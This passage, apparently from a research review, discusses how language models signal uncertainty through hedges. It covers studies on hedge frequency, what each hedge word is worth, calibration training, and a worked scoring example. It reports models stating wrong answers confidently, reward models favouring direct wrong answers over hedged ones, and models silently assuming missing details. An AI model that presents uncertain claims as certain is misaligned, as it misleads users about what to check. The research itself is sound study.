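How often the rule applies depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedges in 53.3% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 0.9%. Both providers show a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace, so the result can depend on how each provider writes its summaries. Telling a model to sound confident could also remove the hedges without removing the errors.

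### Hedges in the answer

The absence of hedges is much weaker evidence that a model is right in an answer than in a trace. *Wrong with Confidence* examined unprompted hedges in the answers of five open models. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers, so a hedge is a reason to check an answer. But most wrong answers had no hedges, which limited the AUROC for detecting errors from hedging to 0.56.

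A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever it is fairly sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They then worked out what each hedge meant for each model:

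1. Sample several more answers to the same question.
2. Take the share of those answers that don't contradict a sentence as the model's confidence in it.
3. Average the confidence of all the sentences that contain a given hedge.

If "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7. Liu and Cohan used values like this to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets, so the meaning of a hedge shifts between tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but this doesn't make its hedges informative, because their values hardly differed from one another.

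Models were better at choosing when to hedge than which hedge to use. When Liu and Cohan ranked the hedges by confidence and counted "no hedge" as one of them, the rankings agreed well across datasets for most models. Excluding "no hedge" lowered the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For such models, a user can learn something from the presence of a hedge but little from the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

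Confidence here means agreement between samples, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample counts as confident. Leaving out hedges would then count as using them consistently, even though the answer is wrong.

### Training models to state doubt

Developers can train models to express doubt more accurately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, brought models' hedges closer to their actual confidence. This training has to overcome an opposing incentive, because the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones.

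Training can also improve the confidence that models state as a number. In a 2026 study described by Althoubi, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to align the stated confidence of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with a signal based on repeated samples. Expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 25.4% to 6.4% across six benchmarks. AUROC improved less, from 0.565 to 0.673.

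Calibration error and AUROC can improve separately. If a model is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 70%, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. A user who wants to know which answers to check needs a high AUROC as well.

The timing of the statement also matters. If a model flags a doubtful step while it is still reasoning, the system can look up the missing fact before the model answers, whereas a confidence score at the end can only prompt a check or another attempt.

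### Showing which part is doubtful

A useful hedge shows the reader what to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a way to score how well an answer's hedging matches the model's confidence. The score is 1 minus the average gap between how decisive each claim sounds and how confident the model is in it.

In the following invented example, all of a model's samples agree that someone was born in Turin, but only 60% agree on 1961. Suppose readers rate a claim without a hedge as 1.0 for decisiveness, "probably" as 0.7 and "it is possible that" as 0.5:

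| Answer | Words | Gap for the city | Gap for the year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Turin in 1961. | 7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| She was born in Turin, probably in 1961. | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| It is possible that she was born in Turin in 1961. | 11 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The second answer shows that only the year needs checking. The third is the longest, and it scores lowest because it expresses as much doubt about the city as about the year, even though the model's confidence in the city is high.

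Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of this measure that weights all confidence levels equally. A model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5, so current models' hedging adds little to their scores.

Model answers also rarely state their assumptions. *Wrong with Confidence* removed a key detail from 142 questions, leaving, for example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases. Only 5.7% of the remaining answers named the person or thing they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing. The extra words in "If you mean Geronimo, Apache" would have told the reader what to check, but a warning based on length alone would treat them as padding.
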